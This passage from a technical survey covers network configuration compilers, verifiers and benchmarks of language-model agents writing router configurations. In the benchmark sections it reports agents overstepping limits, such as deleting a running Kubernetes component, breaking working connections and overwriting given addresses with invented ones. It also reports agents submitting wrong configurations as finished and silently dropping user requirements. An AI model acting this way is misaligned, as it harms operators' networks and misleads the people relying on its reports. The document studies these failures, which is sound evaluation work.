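Once an operator has decided what a request means and written it as a specification, a program can calculate the configuration from it. Clarify calculated the position of one rule in one list, whereas a network compiler calculates the settings of every router from a specification of the whole network. If the compiler is correct, M(C) ⊆ S holds by construction, so nobody has to check the configuration for violations afterwards.

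The calculation is hard to do by hand, mainly because links fail. *Don't Mind the Gap* (Beckett, Mahajan and colleagues, 2016) describes a data centre with two groups of servers, one public and one internal. Its border routers, X and Y, announce to the internet only the prefixes they learn from the public group's routers. This works until both of X's links to the internal group fail. X then learns the internal prefixes by a detour through Y and the public group's routers, and announces them to the internet. Banning such detours stops the leak but creates another fault. X announces the public prefixes as a single block, so after certain failures it attracts traffic for prefixes it can no longer reach.

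### Propane: from paths to BGP rules

Beckett and colleagues' compiler, Propane, takes a map of the network and a policy about the paths that traffic may follow. In a policy, `exit(ProvA)` stands for all paths that leave the network through Provider A. The `&` operator combines two conditions, and `>>` ranks paths, so traffic uses a lower-ranked path only when no higher-ranked one is available.

Suppose the company with two providers prefers Provider A because it is cheaper, and R1 hosts the company's own prefix, 203.0.113.0/24. In the syntax of Propane's *Language Overview*, the no-transit goal becomes:

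```
define OWN = 203.0.113.0/24
define transit(X,Y) = enter(X+Y) & exit(X+Y)
define main = {
  OWN  => end(R1),
  true => exit(ProvA >> ProvB) & not transit(ProvA,ProvB)
}
```

The word "true" covers every destination that no earlier line covers, which here means the rest of the internet. All traffic from outside enters the company through one of the two providers, so the ban on transit leaves only paths that start inside. Paths that leave through Provider A rank first, and those through Provider B are the backup.

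Announcements travel in the opposite direction to traffic, so the compiler reverses each path pattern and turns it into a finite automaton. The automaton reads a path hop by hop and tracks whether it still fits the pattern. Let *a* and *b* be the states of a route that has entered the company from Provider A and Provider B, respectively. Neither state allows the route to leave the company.

The compiler then combines the automata with the network map into a "product graph". Each node pairs a router with a state, and an arrow joins two nodes if the routers share a link and the automaton allows the step:

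```
Provider A -> (R1, a) -> (R2, a)
Provider B -> (R2, b) -> (R1, b)
```

The no-transit policy is visible as a missing arrow: nothing leads from (R2, a) to Provider B or from (R1, b) to Provider A.

Each router appears in two nodes, so the compiler must choose which route the router should prefer. Copying the ranking is not always safe, because a router has no information about which links have failed elsewhere. Propane accepts a preference only if it is "regret-free", meaning that the other choice would not have led to a better path under any combination of failures. Preferring *a* to *b* is regret-free because no path ranks above those through Provider A.

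Finally, the compiler writes the rules, using community tags to carry the state from one router to the next. Before any simplification, and in a notation close to Propane's vendor-neutral output, the rules for outside destinations are:

```
Router R1
  Match peer=ProvA                 Export comm<-a, peer<-R2
  Match[LP=99] peer=R2, comm=b     (no export)
Router R2
  Match peer=R1, comm=a            (no export)
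  Match[LP=99] peer=ProvB          Export comm<-b, peer<-R1
```

LP is the local preference. The default is 100, so routers choose a route from Provider A over one with 99. Further rules make R1 announce the company's own prefix to Provider A and R2, and make R2 announce it to Provider B.

Like the hand-written route maps, the compiled configuration relies on tags. If a route loses its tag on the way, the hand-written TO-B leaks it to Provider B, but under the compiled rules R2 would drop it, because they permit only what the product graph allows. The company may lose a path, but it would not break any promise to its providers.

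Propane also catches an omission that the no-transit specification allowed in the first example. Without the line for OWN, the company's prefix would fall under "true", and its paths would end outside the company. Propane reports an error if the author gives a prefix no destination at all, because the policy would otherwise let every router claim that prefix.

The compiler guarantees that, under any combination of link and router failures, traffic uses the best available path that the policy allows. If no allowed path is left, dropping the traffic is the correct result. Prefixes announced as a single block are an exception, because failures can cut off part of the block. For these, the compiler calculates a number of failures below which no part of the block can be cut off.

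Beckett and colleagues also assume that BGP is the only routing protocol in the network, or that any others are correctly configured and do not interfere with it. They further assume that neighbours implement BGP correctly and honour agreements about communities and MEDs. Like the hand-written configuration, the compiled rules control only announcements, so they do not stop Provider A from sending packets for Provider B's customers anyway.

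The method works on networks of realistic size. Beckett and colleagues translated a large cloud provider's policies into specifications of 43 lines for its backbone and 31 for its data centres, not counting definitions such as lists of prefixes and customers. Compilation took less than nine minutes even for the largest networks they tried.

### NetComplete: filling the gaps in a sketch

Propane writes the BGP configuration from scratch, but most operators already have one. In a 2019 retrospective under the same title, Beckett, Mahajan and colleagues call this an obstacle to adoption because Propane was designed for new networks and has no mechanism for changing a policy step by step.

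*NetComplete* (El-Hassany et al., 2018) starts from the existing configuration instead. The operator replaces the parts that may change with holes, producing a "sketch", and states requirements such as a preferred or forbidden path. NetComplete turns each hole into a variable and describes the routing protocols, the network and the requirements in one logical formula. A constraint solver then fills the holes by searching for values that make the formula true.

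For OSPF, a protocol in which each link has a cost and routers use the cheapest path, the requirement that a path P be used means

Σ cost(e) over links e in P < Σ cost(e) over links e in Q, for every other path Q between the same endpoints

A large network has too many alternative paths to list, so NetComplete starts with a few, uses the solver to find link costs, and computes the resulting lowest-cost path. If this is not the required path P, NetComplete adds it to the formula and tries again, a method called counterexample-guided synthesis. For BGP, NetComplete first works out what the fixed parts of the sketch already determine, so that the solver receives a smaller formula. It can complete configurations for up to 200 routers within a few minutes.

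The output is guaranteed to meet the requirements as long as the formula describes the protocols correctly and the holes are in the right places. Nazari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Localized Explanations for Automatically Synthesized Network Configurations*, object that placing the holes correctly requires an operator who understands the old configuration well enough to know which parts need changing.

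### Errors that a correct compiler leaves

Both tools address M(C) ⊆ S but not the other three conditions. Of those three, S ⊆ G is the most at risk of failing, because a solver may choose any configuration that the specification allows, including one that produces behavior outside G.

Take the route map TO-B on R2 and replace both of its actions with holes:

```
route-map TO-B ?x 10
 match community LEARNED-FROM-A
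route-map TO-B ?y 20
```

There are four ways to fill them:

| x | y | Provider A's routes | The company's own prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| deny | permit | Blocked | Announced |
| deny | deny | Blocked | Not announced |
| permit | permit | Leaked | Announced |
| permit | deny | Leaked | Not announced |

The no-transit requirement rules out the last two rows. The first two both satisfy it, so the solver can return either, although only one keeps the company reachable through Provider B. Nazari and colleagues describe a similar network, with one customer and two providers, in which the solver prevents transit by blocking every route to one provider. This also stops that provider from sending any traffic to the customer.

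The second property that Tang and colleagues added would exclude this solution too. But operators can add only the requirements they think of, and a harmful solution may be hard to spot. *Explainable Network Verification via Localized Subspecification* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that the network must not announce private prefixes within 10.0.0.0/16. A filter that blocks all of 10.0.0.0/8 satisfies the rule, but it blocks 256 times as many addresses as the rule requires, including some that the operator wanted to announce.

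Their tool, SpecLens, calculates how much freedom each setting has while the rest of the configuration stays fixed. For a filter line with prefix p and minimum length l, the result is

10.0.0.0/16 ⊆ Addr(p) and l ≤ 16

where Addr(p) is the set of addresses in p. An operator who sees this next to a line for 10.0.0.0/8 can tell that the filter is broader than it needs to be. In a study with 15 professional operators and 8 graduate students, such explanations raised accuracy by 52% and saved 23% of the time. They reveal excess only to someone who looks for it, though, and two edits that are each safe alone can break the network together.

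One of Nazari's co-authors ran into a related problem with NetComplete, when a specification did not cover some link failures. The specification ranked two paths from a customer to a destination: preferably through routers R3 and R1 to Provider 1, otherwise through R3 and R2 to Provider 2. The co-author assumed that the network could use any other path as a last resort, but NetComplete blocked all paths that the specification did not list. If the links R3–R1 and R2–Provider 2 both failed, the customer would lose its connection to the destination, although the path R3–R2–R1–Provider 1 still worked. The network behaves as intended while both links are up, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem. In Propane, operators can permit all remaining paths by adding ">> any", but they have to remember to add it.

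**Conflicting intents.** Sometimes no configuration satisfies everything the operator asks for. Suppose one intent sends traffic from router K to router T along K–L–M–T, and another sends traffic from L to T along L–N–T, perhaps to spread the load. Either is easy to achieve alone. Together, in OSPF, they require

cost(LM) + cost(MT) < cost(LN) + cost(NT)

and also the reverse, because the cost of K–L cancels out of the first comparison. Manually entered routes would not help either, since L forwards by destination address and treats traffic from K like its own. Lumi's classifier could only estimate whether two policies clash. A solver can prove it, provided that both intents are in the formula.

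Other conflicts come from BGP itself. Beckett and colleagues describe a network in which traffic from A to G should take A–B–D–E–G, with A–C–D–F–G as a backup. Router D has to choose between E and F without information about whether the link A–B works. If D prefers E and A–B fails, traffic takes A–C–D–E–G, which the policy forbids. Filters can block that path, but then the permitted backup goes unused. BGP cannot implement this policy under all failures, and Propane rejects it. Propane's test is conservative, so it may also reject some policies that BGP could implement.

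Some conflicts in a Propane policy produce no error because the language gives them a meaning. When two lines cover the same prefix, the earlier one takes precedence, so the ambiguity over rule order reappears in the specification. Joining two contradictory path conditions with & produces an empty set of allowed paths, which is also how Propane represents a deliberate instruction to drop traffic. The compiler separately checks for places that should be reachable under the policy but are not.

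Propane generates only BGP settings, and NetComplete handles static routes, OSPF and BGP. Neither can configure firewall rules or bandwidth guarantees. Engineers can combine Propane's output with other settings, but its guarantee then holds only if those settings don't interfere, which Propane does not check. In their retrospective, Beckett and colleagues defend such small models as the way to understand a complicated system, but admit that the omissions will frustrate practitioners.

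The specification may also be missing a rule that everyone in the organisation takes for granted. Beckett and colleagues wrote the cloud provider's policies from the English document that guided its engineers. When they checked the result with the backbone's operator, they learned of a policy that was not in the document. Without that conversation, Propane would have compiled the incomplete policies, and its guarantees would have applied only to those.

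Zhang and colleagues report that production networks still rarely use such tools, although some large operators have built their own, such as Meta's Aura and Alibaba's Jinjing. The researchers say the tools are rarely used because their output is hard to understand. Another reason is that operators must learn a formal language, which language models might make unnecessary.

### Language models in front of a solver

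Liu, Tan and colleagues, in *ChatGosen* (2026), let operators write in English and keep the calculation in ordinary software. A language model, GPT-4o, receives the request and the network map and breaks the task into small steps of the form

(device, operation, other device, value)

For a request to prefer the path B–C–E to B–D–E, the language model writes steps that include (B, set-cost, C, ?), where the question mark stands for a value the model must not guess. A deterministic module finds link costs that satisfy cost(BC) + cost(CE) < cost(BD) + cost(DE), for example 1 for BC and CE and 2 for BD and DE. The language model then turns the completed steps into vendor commands using stored examples, and a checker sends back anything with invalid syntax.

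Liu and colleagues tested ChatGosen in a simulator on real network maps with 16 to 64 routers. They compared it with GPT-4o alone and with a version in which GPT-4o could call the deterministic module but did not first break the request into steps. The figures give the share of the intended forwarding paths that appeared:

| Network | GPT-4o alone | With calculation, no steps | ChatGosen |
|---|---|---|---|
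| 16 routers, 1 intent | 23% | 87% | 100% |
| 32 routers, 2 intents | 14% | 72% | 95% |
| 64 routers, 3 intents | 11% | 46% | 89% |

Most of the improvement on the smallest network comes from the calculation, but the explicit steps matter more as the task grows. GPT-4o is an old model, so the first column is a poor guide to what current models can do unaided. The measure is also lenient because it counts the intended paths that are present but ignores unwanted ones. A configuration that carried all of the company's own traffic correctly could score 100% even if it leaked routes between the company's providers.

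Handling several intents at once was harder for GPT-4o than handling larger networks. With a single intent, it found exactly the right steps on networks of every size. With two or three, it sometimes omitted a step, added an unnecessary one or attached a value to the wrong device. Liu and colleagues trace most failures to this stage and few to the calculation or the final commands. The deterministic module can't detect a missing step because it never receives the English request, and the checker can't because it tests only syntax.

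The translation can also add requirements. In an example that Liu and colleagues use to explain the method, an intent prefers path P₁ over P₂ and P₃. Their formula reads

cost(P₁) < cost(P₂) < cost(P₃)

which also ranks P₂ above P₃, something the intent never asked for. The solver will satisfy this formula exactly. Traffic will then always fall back to P₂ first, and if another intent needs the opposite order, the solver will find a conflict that the operator did not create.

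A stricter way to control the model is to limit what it may write. Bekri, Abane and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Language Models and Formal Methods for Intent-Driven Optical Network Design*, do this for planning fibre networks, which comes before router configuration. GPT-4o-mini must rephrase each request as a sentence in a fixed grammar. The sentence must list the sites to connect, and any budget must be a dollar amount, so "a fair budget" fails. The software returns formatting errors to the model and asks the user for missing information.

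After this check, the model describes the task for a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Experts wrote the general rules, such as what laying a fibre requires, and the model supplies the sites, the budget and the goals. If the planner finds a sequence, the model turns it into a readable design. Otherwise, the planner reports that there is none.

Bekri and colleagues tested the grammar stage on 90 requests. It accepted 29 of the 30 valid requests and detected 58 of the 60 with deliberate errors. It caught all 15 requests with missing sites, all 15 with invalid roles for a site, and all 15 with invalid compliance demands. Of the 15 with vague values, such as "reasonable latency", it caught 13. In the other two, the model left out the whole requirement, and the remaining sentence was grammatical.

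The difference comes from the grammar, which requires sites in every sentence but makes latency and budget optional. A sentence without them therefore looks as if the user didn't care about them. Bekri and colleagues count the model's tendency to omit vague terms as a strength, because it avoids inventing precise values. But it also drops something the user asked for without telling them, as in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues. The grammar checks only the sentence, so it would also accept an invented number. Comparing the sentence with the original request, requirement by requirement, could catch both errors.

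The planner can similarly miss errors in the formal problem, because it proves only that its plan reaches the goal stated there, and a language model wrote that goal. In the first case study, a user wants three sites with at least three geographically separate fibre paths between each pair. The planner produces a 16-step plan that costs $1.4 million, within the $1.5 million budget, and Bekri and colleagues report that it meets every constraint. But only three of the steps lay fibre, one for each pair of sites. If each of these steps creates one route, any two sites have only two separate paths, the direct one and the one through the third site. The paper does not explain where the third path comes from.

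Physical limits are easier to enforce when the formal rules include them. One test request asked for 15 sites across the continental United States with a latency below one millisecond. Light in fibre covers about 200 kilometres in that time, and a coast-to-coast link of 4,000 kilometres takes about 20 milliseconds. The request was well formed, so the grammar accepted it, but the planner found it infeasible. The system then explained the limit to the user and fell back on a network layout produced by the language model alone. The user learned that the requirement could not be met but received a design that no planner had checked. The system would have kept using the planner if it had asked the user which requirement to relax, as it already does when sites are missing.

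## Errors language models make when they write configuration

ChatGosen leaves the calculation to ordinary software, but many researchers let the language model write the configuration itself. Nothing then guarantees M(C) ⊆ S, so researchers can only find out how often it holds by experiment. The results depend heavily on how they decide whether a configuration is correct.

### Similar text and accepted commands

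*NetConfEval* (Wang, Scazzariello and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark for language models in this field. Much of it covers steps that come before writing the configuration, such as turning sentences into a formal specification. GPT-4-Turbo did this almost perfectly when it received fewer than 20 requirements at a time.

In the final step, GPT-4-Turbo had to write FRRouting configurations for four small teaching networks, with about ten lines per router. One network used BGP, one used RIP, an old protocol in which routers prefer the path with the fewest hops, and two used OSPF. Without the manual, the model's configurations for the BGP and RIP networks loaded without errors in all five attempts, but none of its OSPF configurations loaded. Supplying the right chapter of the manual solved the problem. Supplying the whole manual helped much less, with one of five attempts loading for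 one OSPF network and three of five for the other.

GPT-4-Turbo is long out of date, but the scoring method has a problem that still matters. Wang and colleagues discarded configurations that failed to load and compared the text of the rest with a reference solution. Politis (2026), in *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations*, gives an example of how this can mislead. In OSPF, a "network" line turns the protocol on for every interface whose address matches. The line ends with a wildcard mask, in which 0 means that this part of the address must match and 255 means that it can be anything. Suppose a router has four interfaces, with addresses from 195.251.44.1 to 195.251.47.1. An engineer can write one line:

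```
network 195.251.0.0 0.0.255.255 area 0
```

or four lines, one for each interface, starting with:

```
network 195.251.44.1 0.0.0.0 area 0
```

Both versions have the same effect, but their text similarity is only about 0.55, where 1 means identical. It is more dangerous when commands look almost identical but have different effects, as Alsamarneh and Alhussein's two "mac-limit" commands do.

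That a router accepts a configuration is also weak evidence that the configuration is correct. Twabi, Ding and Kondo (2026), in *NetAgentBench*, discuss the line "ip ospf 1 area 0", which turns on OSPF for a single interface. The line is grammatical, but it fails if the interface has no address, OSPF process 1 does not exist or another line conflicts with it. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) points out that checking whether packets arrive is not enough either. In the company with two providers, every such test could succeed while R2 leaked Provider A's routes.

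### One run, four mistakes

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie et al., 2026) judges configurations by what the network does. An agent (a language model that works in steps) receives a request in English and a small network of emulated routers running a vendor's real software. It has at most 20 turns, in which it can read configurations, enter commands, run diagnostics, wait, or submit its work. Hidden tests then check the routers, for example whether a route has the right next hop.

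One of the published runs contains several kinds of mistake. Four routers form a ring: Core connects to Aria and Brick, which both connect to Eason. Core announces three prefixes over RIP, and the agent has to meet three requirements:

- Traffic for 1.1.1.0/24 must enter Core over the link from Brick.
- Brick must send traffic for 11.11.11.0/24 the long way round, through Eason.
- Eason must have no route to 111.111.111.0/24, but Aria and Brick must keep theirs.

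The agent used offset lists, which add hops to selected routes to make them less attractive. In RIP, a distance of 16 hops means that the destination is unreachable. On Core, the agent entered:

```
ip access-list standard P1
 permit 1.1.1.0 0.0.0.255
 offset-list P1 out 5 Ethernet0/0
```

The router rejected the last line because offset lists belong in the RIP section of the configuration. The agent corrected this and later turned to the third requirement, again on Core:

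```
router rip
 offset-list P3 out 16 Ethernet0/0
```

Core accepted this line, which contains two mistakes. Ethernet0/0 leads to Aria, so Aria lost a route it was supposed to keep, while Eason still learned the route from Brick. The new list also replaced P1, which used the same interface, and so undid the first requirement.

The agent found both problems by reading the routing tables. It restored P1 and moved the other rule to Eason, where it first tried a command that the router did not recognise. In all, the agent made four mistakes, and the routers rejected only two of them. It submitted on turn 19 and passed every hidden test.

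Errors like these fall into five classes, according to what they break:

| What breaks | Example | Effect | Rejected by the router? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | `offset-list P1 out 5 Ethernet0/0` inside an access list | The line has no effect | Yes |
| Topology | `offset-list P3 out 16 Ethernet0/0` on Core instead of a rule on Eason | The wrong router loses the route | No |
| Parameter value | `network 195.0.0.0 255.255.255.255 area 0` on a border router | OSPF also runs on links to other networks | No |
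| Policy meaning | P3 on the interface that P1 already uses | The second policy cancels the first | No |
| Values given in the task | Link addresses in 10.x instead of the required 192.168.x | The network works, but it is not the one requested | No |

The wildcard in the third row matches every address. Politis correctly lists this line as another valid option for the router with four interfaces, because OSPF should run on all of them. On the company's R1, the same line would also turn on OSPF towards Provider A. Whether a value is right therefore depends on the rest of the network, which a syntax checker does not examine.

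### How often agents succeed

Liu and colleagues built their tasks from vendor manuals, public tutorials and community exercises. A language model converted these into 96 templates, 41 of them about BGP. Human reviewers checked the templates, and scripts confirmed in the emulator that the reference solutions worked. The researchers then generated five versions of each template with different addresses, names and other parameters, which gave 480 tasks. They tested four models, each with its reasoning mode on and off, for a total of 3,840 runs.

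| Model | Reasoning | Test-case score | Tasks passed | Configuration F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 0.337 | 4.6% | 0.508 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 0.457 | 9.4% | 0.582 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 0.656 | 23.3% | 0.684 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 0.728 | 42.1% | 0.682 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Off | 0.914 | 65.6% | 0.759 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | On | 0.933 | 79.4% | 0.739 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Off | 0.961 | 85.2% | 0.796 |
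| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | On | 0.862 | 73.8% | 0.692 |

The test-case score is the average share of tests that a run passes, while a task counts as passed only if all its tests succeed. If q is the pass rate and f is the average score on failed tasks, the overall score is

s = q + (1 − q) · f

For the best setup, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, s = 0.961 and q = 0.852, so f is about 0.74. This means that it passed about three quarters of the tests, on average, on the tasks it failed. The weakest setup, Qwen3-8B without reasoning, passed about 30% of the tests on the tasks it failed.

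The pass rate is more useful to operators. A configuration that correctly announces the company's own prefix but leaks Provider A's routes would pass half of a two-part test, even though no operator would want to install it.

The last column, configuration F1, compares the agent's changes with the reference configuration. The results confirm that similarity to the reference is a poor guide to whether the changes pass. Turning on reasoning nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's pass rate, from 23.3% to 42.1%, but barely changed its F1. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, F1 fell while the pass rate rose by almost 14 points.

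The best setup failed 71 of the 480 tasks. It ran out of turns in 55 of them and submitted a wrong configuration as finished in the other 16. It also ran out of turns in 58 runs where the network was already correct. The wrong submissions are more worrying because operators can easily notice an agent that never finishes. Wrong configurations made up about 4% of the best setup's submissions, compared with 83% for Qwen3-8B with reasoning.

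Even the 85.2% may be too high, because the hidden tests check for unwanted behaviour only where the request explicitly forbids it. An agent that met every stated requirement but also leaked routes could still pass. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to add formal verification tools. The networks are also small, and each uses equipment from a single vendor.

Scores also varied between versions of the same task template, and in the median setup these differences accounted for 57% of the variation. Changing the addresses may have turned some successes into failures, but the study cannot separate this effect from the models' randomness.

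### Why runs fail

From the failed runs, Liu and colleagues identified four patterns, although they do not report how common each one is.

The simplest kind of error comes from missing knowledge. In one task, the agent had to configure RIP route summarization, which combines several prefixes into a single announcement. On Cisco routers, the interface command "ip summary-address rip" does this. The agent instead created static routes that discard packets and redistributed them into RIP, which resembles common practice in BGP and OSPF. The expected summary never appeared, and the extra redistribution disturbed the existing RIP settings.

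In other runs, the agent changed values it should have kept. One task involved LDP VPLS, a service that connects distant sites as if they shared one Ethernet switch. The request specified link addresses beginning with 192.168, but the agent made up its own scheme of 10.x addresses and /30 prefixes. The resulting configuration was consistent and looked sensible, but it failed the tests, which checked for next hops at the specified addresses. Liu and colleagues suspect that models fall back on patterns from their training data. They suggest that the software around the model should block any command that overwrites an address or AS number given in the task. This would be easy to implement because it requires no understanding of routing.

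The remaining patterns concern how agents use their turns. Some agents hesitated. In one BGP task, the agent kept checking the state of its connections and the advertised routes but never finished setting them up. Others gave up too early. In a task about BGP peer groups, which let several neighbours share settings, an agent submitted on its second turn without configuring anything, although other models solved the task completely.

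This last pattern helps explain why reasoning made DeepSeek-V4-Pro worse. With reasoning on, the model sometimes wrote several actions in one turn, although the interface accepts only one. When it received the error message, it submitted immediately instead of sending the actions one by one. Such early submissions rose from zero to 7.9% of runs. If these runs would otherwise have matched the model's usual score, they account for up to three quarters of the drop in score from 0.961 to 0.862.

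The model's networking commands did not get worse in any obvious way, since routers rejected about 2% of its actions both with and without reasoning. The drop is therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning helps with routing problems. A more forgiving interface, or a rule against submitting before making any change, might have prevented much of the drop. The smaller Qwen models also produced more malformed actions when reasoning, but reasoning still helped them overall.

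### Agents that damage a network

An agent can also make things worse when a network already carries traffic. *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measures this separately from correctness. In one type of task, its software introduces hidden faults into a working network, which an agent must then repair. A run is correct if the network works at the end, but safe only if every step respects the constraints, such as not breaking a working connection. Two other types of task concern data-centre capacity and the network policies of Kubernetes, a system that runs software on clusters of machines.

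The agents used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both now old, and averaged only 13–38% on large, realistic sets of tasks. In one routing task, an agent assigned incorrect addresses and broke working connections. Another issued commands in the wrong order, giving an interface its address before activating it. In a Kubernetes task, an agent deleted a running component and interrupted the service it was supposed to repair.

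Zhou and colleagues also show how many tasks a fair comparison requires. A pass rate p measured on N tasks has a 95% margin of error of

±1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/N)

At a pass rate of 40%, the margin of error is about 8 points for 150 tasks and 2 points for 2,000. Two agents appeared about equally safe on 150 Kubernetes tasks, but one was noticeably less safe when tested on 2,000.

NetAgentBench has far fewer runs. Twabi and colleagues gave four models five tasks on FRRouting, with up to 100 turns and 30 minutes per run. GPT-5 succeeded in 24% of its 75 runs, ahead of Qwen3-Coder-30b (12%), Llama 3.3 (6.7%) and Qwen3-Coder-Next (5.3%). GPT-5 succeeded in 60% of runs on the easiest task, a RIP network with four routers, but in 13.3% on the OSPF tasks and 16.7% on the BGP tasks. The paper describes 25 repetitions per task, but these percentages and the total of 75 runs are consistent with 15. With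 15 runs, the margin of error on the 60% success rate is about 25 percentage points.

OSPF was difficult because each step depends on earlier ones: addresses come first, then areas, then connections between neighbours. An early mistake made later checks fail, and agents often responded by undoing correct settings. Twabi and colleagues call this and similar behaviour a "meltdown", with signs that include entering the same command four times in a row and issuing three destructive commands within a span of five. GPT-5 had the highest meltdown rate, 38.7%, partly because it kept trying for longer. Llama 3.3 stopped after an average of 3.6 turns, so it had less time to do damage.

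They also check whether a finished configuration survives being entered again, as happens when automation software reapplies settings. Consider these lines:

```
router ospf 1
 passive-interface default
 no passive-interface eth0
```

The second line stops OSPF from contacting neighbours on any interface, and the third allows it again on eth0. This is harmless on a new router, but repeating the lines on a running one can briefly interrupt the connection to the neighbour on eth0, even though the configuration is the same before and after.

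The scores of 85.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 24% for GPT-5 cannot be compared directly, because these studies used different tasks, time limits and criteria. Du (2026), in *From Fragmented Benchmarks to an Interoperable Format for Evaluating Network LLM Agents*, lists such incompatibilities as a reason results in this field are hard to compare. A draft by Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), *A Framework to Evaluate LLM Agents for Network Configuration*, proposes a common framework.

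### Translating between vendors

A company that replaces a Nokia router with a Huawei one needs the old configuration in the new syntax. This might seem easier than starting from English, because the old configuration is already precise. However, the two vendors organise their settings differently. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *INTA*, give the example of an interface that runs OSPF and uses BFD, a protocol that detects link failures quickly. On the Nokia router, the OSPF section lists the interface:

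```
ospf 0
 area 0.0.0.x
  interface "IF_NAME"
   bfd-enable
```

On the Huawei router, the interface section refers to OSPF instead:

```
interface GigabitEthernet1/3/14
 ospf enable 100 area 0.0.0.x
 ospf bfd enable
```

Line-by-line translation fails here because the Nokia text has no direct counterpart to "ospf enable". When GPT-4o translated a similar fragment without help, it omitted this command and put other settings in the wrong section. Without the command, OSPF does not run on the interface, even if every other line is valid.

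Wei and colleagues' system, INTA, first has a language model describe what each fragment is for. It uses the description to find relevant pages in the new device's manuals, which run to more than 20,000 pages, and then translates one fragment at a time. A syntax checker reports invalid lines to the model, and a language model also compares the meaning of the two versions. The researchers tested INTA on 1,063 lines of configuration from 53 files, 16 of them from real networks:

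| Measure | DeepSeek-V3 alone | With INTA |
|---|---|---|
| Lines valid and in the right section | 73.15% | 98.15% |
| Reference commands present | 69.44% | 84.72% |
| Reference lines reproduced exactly | 59.59% | 64.64% |

INTA almost eliminated syntax errors, but its output still lacked about 15% of the commands in the reference translation. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since there is often more than one correct translation. Others could be like the missing "ospf enable", which a syntax checker cannot detect because the remaining text is valid.

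The system gave similar results with GPT-4o and Qwen-Max. On 146 examples from Cisco switches, it raised the rate of valid syntax from 72% to 96.5%, but the share of reference commands that appeared in the output rose only from 70% to 79%. All three models are from 2025 or earlier.

### Results for newer models

Companies have since released stronger models than those in any of these benchmarks. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, a 2026 study of software that chooses between language models, lists scores on a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis: 8 for GPT-4 Turbo, 11 for GPT-4o, 35 for GPT-5 and 62 for Claude Fable 5. The index does not measure networking skill, but the differences are large enough that the older models' failure rates should not be applied to current models. *RoutingBench* (2026) tests the newer GPT-5.4, but on analysing routing changes, not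 writing configurations.

The most recent evidence on writing configuration is a small test that Politis published in October 2026. He gave the free chatbots of OpenAI, Google and Mistral the same short request and a diagram of six Cisco routers in two ASes. He then pasted their first answers into emulated routers and compared the resulting routing tables with those from a handwritten configuration.

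OpenAI's GPT-5.3 produced a fully working network. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made one consequential omission. Its border routers passed routes from OSPF to BGP but not from BGP to OSPF, so the four inner routers learned nothing about the other AS and lacked four of their six routes. In Cisco's syntax, the missing instruction would look something like this:

```
router ospf 1
 redistribute bgp 1 subnets
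```

Mistral Medium 3 left out redistribution in both directions, ran OSPF on the link between the two ASes and changed the AS numbers shown in the diagram. Each router learned only one of its six routes. Like the errors in the larger benchmarks, these included a topology mistake and changes to given values.

GPT-5.3's perfect score comes from one answer about one network, a variant of a public teaching example, so it does not establish a success rate. The score also does not detect surplus routes, because Politis assumes that the routes P from the chatbot's configuration are always a subset of the reference routes Q, which reduces the score to |P|/|Q|. A configuration that missed two of six expected routes but leaked two others would still score 1.

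## How verification tools check a configuration before it is installed

Politis found the chatbots' mistakes by comparing the routing tables their configurations produced with those from a configuration he had written himself. An operator about to change a network rarely has such a reference. A verifier instead starts from a property, such as the ban on transit, and searches a model of the network for a case that violates it. If none exists, M(C) ⊆ S holds for that property.

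Verifiers differ mainly in how many cases they search. A network's behaviour depends on the packet, which links are up and what its neighbours announce. A ping tests one packet in the network's current state. Some verifiers cover every packet but only one set of forwarding rules. Others cover every failure and announcement at once, which takes more computation or more work from the user.

### Packets as sets

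*Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) treats a packet's header as a plain string of bits. An expression such as 1001xxxx, where each x can be 0 or 1, describes all headers that begin with 1001. Any set of headers can be written as a union of such expressions. Two expressions overlap unless one has a 0 where the other has a 1. For example, 11000xxx and xx00010x share the headers 1100010x, while 1100xxxx and 111001xx share none.

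Each device becomes a function. Its input is a set of headers and the port where they arrive, and its output is the sets that leave and their exit ports. To find out which packets can get from host a to host b, the software starts with all possible headers at a and applies the functions along every path. Kazemian and colleagues illustrate this with headers of eight bits:

| Step | Headers |
|---|---|
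| Host a can send anything | xxxxxxxx |
| Router A forwards two ranges | 1001xxxx, 0011xxxx |
| Firewall B admits headers that end in 10 | 1001xx10, 0011xx10 |
| Router C sends some directly to switch E | 10010x10 |
| Router C sends others to D, an address translator | 10011x10 |
| D changes the first three bits to 010 | 01011x10 |
| Host b receives both groups from E | 10010x10, 01011x10 |

Applying the functions backwards shows what a must have sent: 1001xx10, or four of the 256 possible headers.

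For the company with two providers, the same method can expose the gap in the no-transit specification, which covers routes but not packets. The software starts with every packet that Provider A could send to R1 and computes which ones leave R2 for Provider B. This set may contain packets for Provider B's customers if the link from Provider A has no ACL, but it is empty once the ACL is added.

To find loops, the software starts with all possible headers at each port in turn and looks for packets that return to that port. Kazemian and colleagues ran their tool on a laptop to check Stanford University's backbone, which had more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 ACL rules. Building the model took 151 seconds, and searching for loops from 30 ports took another 560 seconds. The search found 12 paths on which packets would circulate until they reached their hop limit. These loops crossed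 between virtual networks that shared switches. Each virtual network had its own loop protection, but nothing stopped packets from passing into another virtual network and back.

They also simulated a typing error. Stanford owned 171.64.0.0/14, and its backbone routers had a rule that dropped packets for unused addresses in this block. If an engineer types /16 instead of /14, the rule covers only a quarter of the block. Packets for the other unused addresses can then loop between the university and its internet provider. The tool found the loop in less than ten minutes and traced it to the faulty line.

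Testing headers of L bits one by one would take 2^L steps. Sets avoid this, but a filter can split a set into several pieces, and in the worst case the pieces multiply at every router. In practice, most pieces match only a few rules. Under that assumption, the running time for a reachability test grows as

O(dR²)

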